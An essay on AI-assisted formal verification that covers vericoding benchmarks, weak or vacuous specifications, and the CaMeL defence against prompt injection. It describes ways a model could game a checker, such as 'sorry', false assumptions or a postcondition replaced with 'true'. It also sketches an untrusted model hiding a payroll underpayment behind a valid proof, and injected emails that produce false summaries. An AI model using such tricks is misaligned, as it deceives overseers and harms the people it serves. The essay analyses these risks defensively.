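Programming languages such as Dafny, Verus and Lean allow an author to deliver a program together with a machine-checked proof. (Verus is an extension of Rust, and Lean is also a proof assistant.) A specification in these languages has two parts. The precondition P describes the inputs the program must handle, and the postcondition Q describes the outputs it may give. If the checker accepts program f, then

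for every x, if P(x), then Q(x, f(x)).

The statement doesn't depend on who wrote f or the proof. As with the certificates that solvers supply, the user has to trust only the checker, the specification, and whatever turns the program into machine code.

Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, give the example of a function that reverses the digits of a number. Given 123, it must return 321. The program keeps two numbers, the digits it still has to process and the result so far, and moves one digit at a time:

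(123, 0), (12, 3), (1, 32), (0, 321).

The specification defines the correct answer by the same process, but with numbers of unlimited size, and requires 0 if the answer is too large for the program's 32-bit numbers. To prove the program correct, Claude Opus 5.5 found a loop invariant, a statement that remains true after every step. The invariant is that continuing the process from the current pair of numbers would give the right answer. This is true at the start, and each step preserves it. At the end no digits remain, so the second number must be the answer.

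Suppose a malicious author makes the function return 0 for 4,077. The correct answer is 7,704, so the theorem is false and a sound checker will reject any proof of it. The author can't avoid this by choosing a rarer input, as he could with tests.

*A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) lists several ways a language model could get a program accepted without proving what it was asked to prove. Lean accepts the word "sorry" in place of a proof, with a warning, and Dafny and Verus allow a program to assume something false, from which anything follows. A model could also replace the postcondition with "true", which every output satisfies, or comment out the specification by opening a comment in one piece of code and closing it in another. The researchers therefore scan each answer for such tricks and don't let the model edit the specification.

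They use the word "vericoding" for producing code and a proof from a formal specification. Their benchmark contains 12,504 specifications from programming exercises, earlier benchmarks and the documentation of mathematical libraries. Language models translated many of them from one language to another. The test gives a model a specification with gaps for the code and the proof. If the checker rejects the result, the model receives the error messages and tries again, usually with five attempts in total. These are the main results for nine models:

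| Language | Tasks | Best single model | Solved by at least one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 2,334 | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 2,166 | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 2,361 | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The figures in the last column come from the paper's abstract, and no single model achieved them. Lean was probably hardest because models had mostly learned to use it for mathematics, and because Dafny and Verus find many proof steps automatically.

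Progress since then has been fast. In June 2026, *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reported verified solutions for 725 of the 782 programs in an older benchmark, DafnyBench. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test, with about a thousand problems from programming competitions. The best model tested, GPT-5.5, could write correct code for 97.51 percent of the problems, but when it was given the correct specification and code and only had to add a proof, it succeeded for 13.82 percent.

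Five months later, Serbanuta and colleagues reported that Opus 5.5 had proved all 1,325 theorems they derived from the benchmark, which then had 1,007 problems. The run took about 35 hours and cost $1,792. The median proof cost $1.20 and took 3.4 minutes. In a second run, a cheaper model tried each theorem first, and the average proof cost about $0.48.

The two results aren't directly comparable. GPT-5.5 had one attempt at a proof in Verus, while Opus 5.5 wrote its proofs in Lean, could experiment for up to three hours, and used a tool made by the researchers' company. Still, the checker accepted 71 percent of the proofs on the first official submission. The researchers also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest proofs, and it failed on only one.

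Using Lean required restating every specification, which could introduce new mistakes. Tests confirmed 658 of the 1,007 restated versions. Of another 178, only a sample of 40 was reviewed, so nobody tested or individually reviewed the remaining 138. A user has to include this translation in the trusted computing base, because a proof about a wrongly translated specification guarantees something the user didn't ask for.

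### A payroll function with a proof

Suppose an office asks an untrusted model for a function that takes a list of employees, each with an identity number, hours worked and an hourly rate in cents, and returns a list of payments. The office demands a proof that the function stays within its own memory and never uses the network. It also adds two sensible conditions, here in Dafny's notation:

```
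ensures |pay| == |staff|
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |staff| ==> pay[i] >= 0
```

The first condition requires one payment for each employee, and the second requires that no payment be negative. The model delivers a function that contains these lines, along with a valid proof of everything the office asked for:

```
amount := staff[i].hours * staff[i].rate;
if staff[i].id == 4077 { amount := amount * 98 / 100; }
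```

Employee 4077 worked 160 hours at 2,500 cents an hour and should receive 400,000 cents. The function pays 392,000, which is 80 dollars too little. The proof is still correct, because the function doesn't touch forbidden memory or the network and the payment isn't negative.

One more clause excludes this:

```
ensures forall i :: 0 <= i < |staff| ==>
    pay[i] == staff[i].hours * staff[i].rate
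```

For employee 4077, the clause requires 400,000 cents. The function returns 392,000, so no valid proof exists. The clause also rules out underpaying any other employee, and together with the first condition it determines the entire output. If the office's pay rules are this simple, the office now has a full functional specification. It still needs the ban on network access, as it did with the sorting routine.

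Clauses that look almost as strong leave gaps. If the office requires only that the payments add up to the right total, the function can move the missing 8,000 cents to an accomplice. A rule that nobody may receive more than they earned prevents that but allows the original theft. If the precondition excludes lists that include employee 4077, the function can pay that employee anything, because the theorem no longer covers those lists. Dafny would make other verified code prove that it never supplies such a list, but ordinary payroll software would call the function without that proof.

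A real payroll is more complicated. If overtime pays one and a half times an hourly rate of 2,501 cents, an hour of overtime earns 3,751.5 cents. The office needs a rounding rule, or the function's author decides who gets the half cent. It also needs rules for taxes, sick leave and unpaid holidays, and has to work these out whether or not it uses a proof.

### Who writes the specification

The office wrote the missing clause itself. If the model also writes the specification, an untrusted source determines what must be proved about its own program. *SpecRL* (2026) gives an extreme example, the postcondition "ensures true", which accepts any result. Its less obvious example is a postcondition that should define the maximum of a list but accepts any number at least as large as every element.

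Published success rates can hide this problem. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 use an existing method to produce Python programs by way of Dafny. On one benchmark, Dafny accepted 99.1 percent of the results, but 94.7 percent of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. For those programs, Dafny had confirmed only that they were well formed and would finish, not that their answers were correct. Only 1.9 percent had a postcondition that referred to a separately defined specification. That figure may understate the share with useful postconditions, because a postcondition can be useful without referring to a separate specification.

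Vempaty and colleagues' own system requires such a reference, but its verified programs still failed hidden tests in 11 percent of cases on one benchmark and 15 percent on another. The proofs were valid, so the most likely explanation is that many of the specifications were wrong.

Several benchmarks measure how well models write specifications. CLEVER, a 2025 collection of 161 problems in Lean, uses the strictest method, requiring a proof that the model's specification is equivalent on every input to a hidden one written by a person. At the time, the best systems could produce the specification, the program and the proofs for both on only one problem. VERINA, another 2025 Lean benchmark, judges specifications mainly by tests, and the best model's specifications were right about half the time. GPT-5.5 scored 57.16 percent on VeriContest in May 2026.

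*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tests specifications that language models wrote for 581 problems from the competition site Codeforces. Competitors there try to break each other's programs with difficult inputs, and the tests use these inputs and the wrong answers they provoked. Gemini 3.1 Pro's specifications passed every test for 77.8 percent of the problems, compared with 57.8 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1 percent for Claude Opus 4.6.

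The most worrying specifications accept every correct example but also let some errors through. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that accepted everything it should for 76.6 percent of the problems. For about a quarter of these, or 19 percent of all the problems, the specification also accepted an invalid input or a wrong answer. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this happened on about 5 percent of the problems. Difficulty doesn't explain all the wrong specifications, since Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3-Codex could write a correct Python program for 153 of 187 problems it had specified wrongly.

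People also write specifications that are too weak. Bursuc and colleagues found that roughly 9 percent of the specifications in a sample of solved tasks were too weak, some because the people who wrote the originals had left something out. Experts reviewed VeriContest's specifications, but tests with deliberately wrong answers still exposed 60 incomplete ones. One problem asks for the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 twice if the number isn't there. The original specification also accepted −9 and −8.

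Asking a model to review the specification doesn't reliably solve the problem. GPT-5.3-Codex approved 49 of 191 of its own incorrect specifications. Tests do better, but the errors in these specifications were honest mistakes. A malicious author could add an exception for employee 4077, which a test would probably miss unless it happened to include that employee. The exception would have to appear in the text of the specification, though, where a careful reader is more likely to notice it than in a program of 100,000 lines.

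A good specification can still leave out the systems a program interacts with. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that coordinate data across several computers and have machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or gave users wrong results. Eleven were in unproved code that connected the systems to the network and the disk, three were in the specifications, and two were in the verification tools. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered.

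The proofs therefore held for the parts they covered, and most of the bugs came from false assumptions about the unproved parts. The same could happen in the office. If a payroll function that has been proved correct returns 400,000 cents and another program writes the payments into a file for the bank, an error or a backdoor in the second program can still change the amount.

### An information-flow rule for AI agents

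Some tasks people give language models have no specification. For example, an AI agent, a model that can use tools such as email, might summarize a supplier's message. Such an agent is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the model in the text it reads.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, a defence that applies information-flow control to this problem. One model receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the untrusted messages and extracts information from them, but it can't use tools. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and blocks any action that breaks a policy. For example, it can stop the program from sending a private document to an address that isn't allowed to receive it. Instructions in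 a supplier's email can't add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program never read the email.

The CaMeL paper states that the system does not defend against attacks that alter only the text of a result. If the user asks for a summary, an email can make the second model write a false one. No private data leaves and the program runs as planned, so the interpreter has nothing to block. A manager who approves invoices from these summaries could pay 9,000 dollars for an order that cost 900.

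The limit applies to code too, since a program is also text. Suppose a developer asks the agent to adapt an example from a website. CaMeL can record that the resulting program depends on the website, and a policy can stop it from running automatically. But if the developer wants to use the program, that record doesn't help them decide whether it is correct.

### Will AI make full specifications affordable?

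Some researchers think AI will soon make full verification practical for ordinary software. Metz reported in The New York Times on &Truth, one of several companies that want to use AI and Lean to prove programs free of bugs. Clark Barrett, a Stanford professor who co-founded the company, told him, "It is possible to do something that was not possible before." Barrett has a commercial interest in the idea, but the VeriContest results support him on proofs. seL4's hand-written proof was about twenty times as long as the kernel. If a proof costs a dollar or two, users have less reason to settle for a narrow property just because it is easier to prove. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future where people write only specifications.

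AI can also help with the specifications. For at least 86 percent of the problems in Verus-SpecGym, one or more of the six models wrote a specification that passed every test. A user could ask several models for specifications, have another model try to prove them equivalent, and examine only the differences. This works less well if the models make the same mistake, and copies of one malicious model could all leave the same gap.

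The main argument against this optimism is that somebody still has to decide what the program should do. Metz notes that AI can begin a proof only after somebody has defined how the application should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will happen once people use it. Competition problems avoid this difficulty because they come with detailed descriptions of valid inputs and correct answers. Xie and colleagues also excluded problems that needed decimal arithmetic or complicated data structures. Opus 5.5's perfect score therefore shows that the model can prove programs correct when somebody else supplies the specification, but it is little evidence of how much work it would take to write one for payroll software.

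Existing software can sometimes serve as the specification. In principle, Sumner could have required a proof that the Rust version of Bun always behaves like the Zig version. This would have caught many of the 19 regressions, but it would also have preserved the 128 bugs that the Rust version fixes. Allowing those fixes would have required a list of permitted differences, and nobody could have listed all 128 bugs in advance.

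Reading a specification also takes work. The longest program in VeriContest has 334 lines and the longest specification has 220. A user who has to understand both the problem and a specification that long saves little effort over reading the program. The saving is much larger for tasks such as sorting or multiplication modulo a prime, where a complicated program has a short specification.

So far, there is much stronger evidence that proofs can be made easy to produce than that specifications can. Payroll software could probably be specified, because laws and contracts already set out most of the rules, and accountants can settle the rest. Even then, whenever tax law changed, somebody would have to update the specification and check that it still described what employees should be paid.
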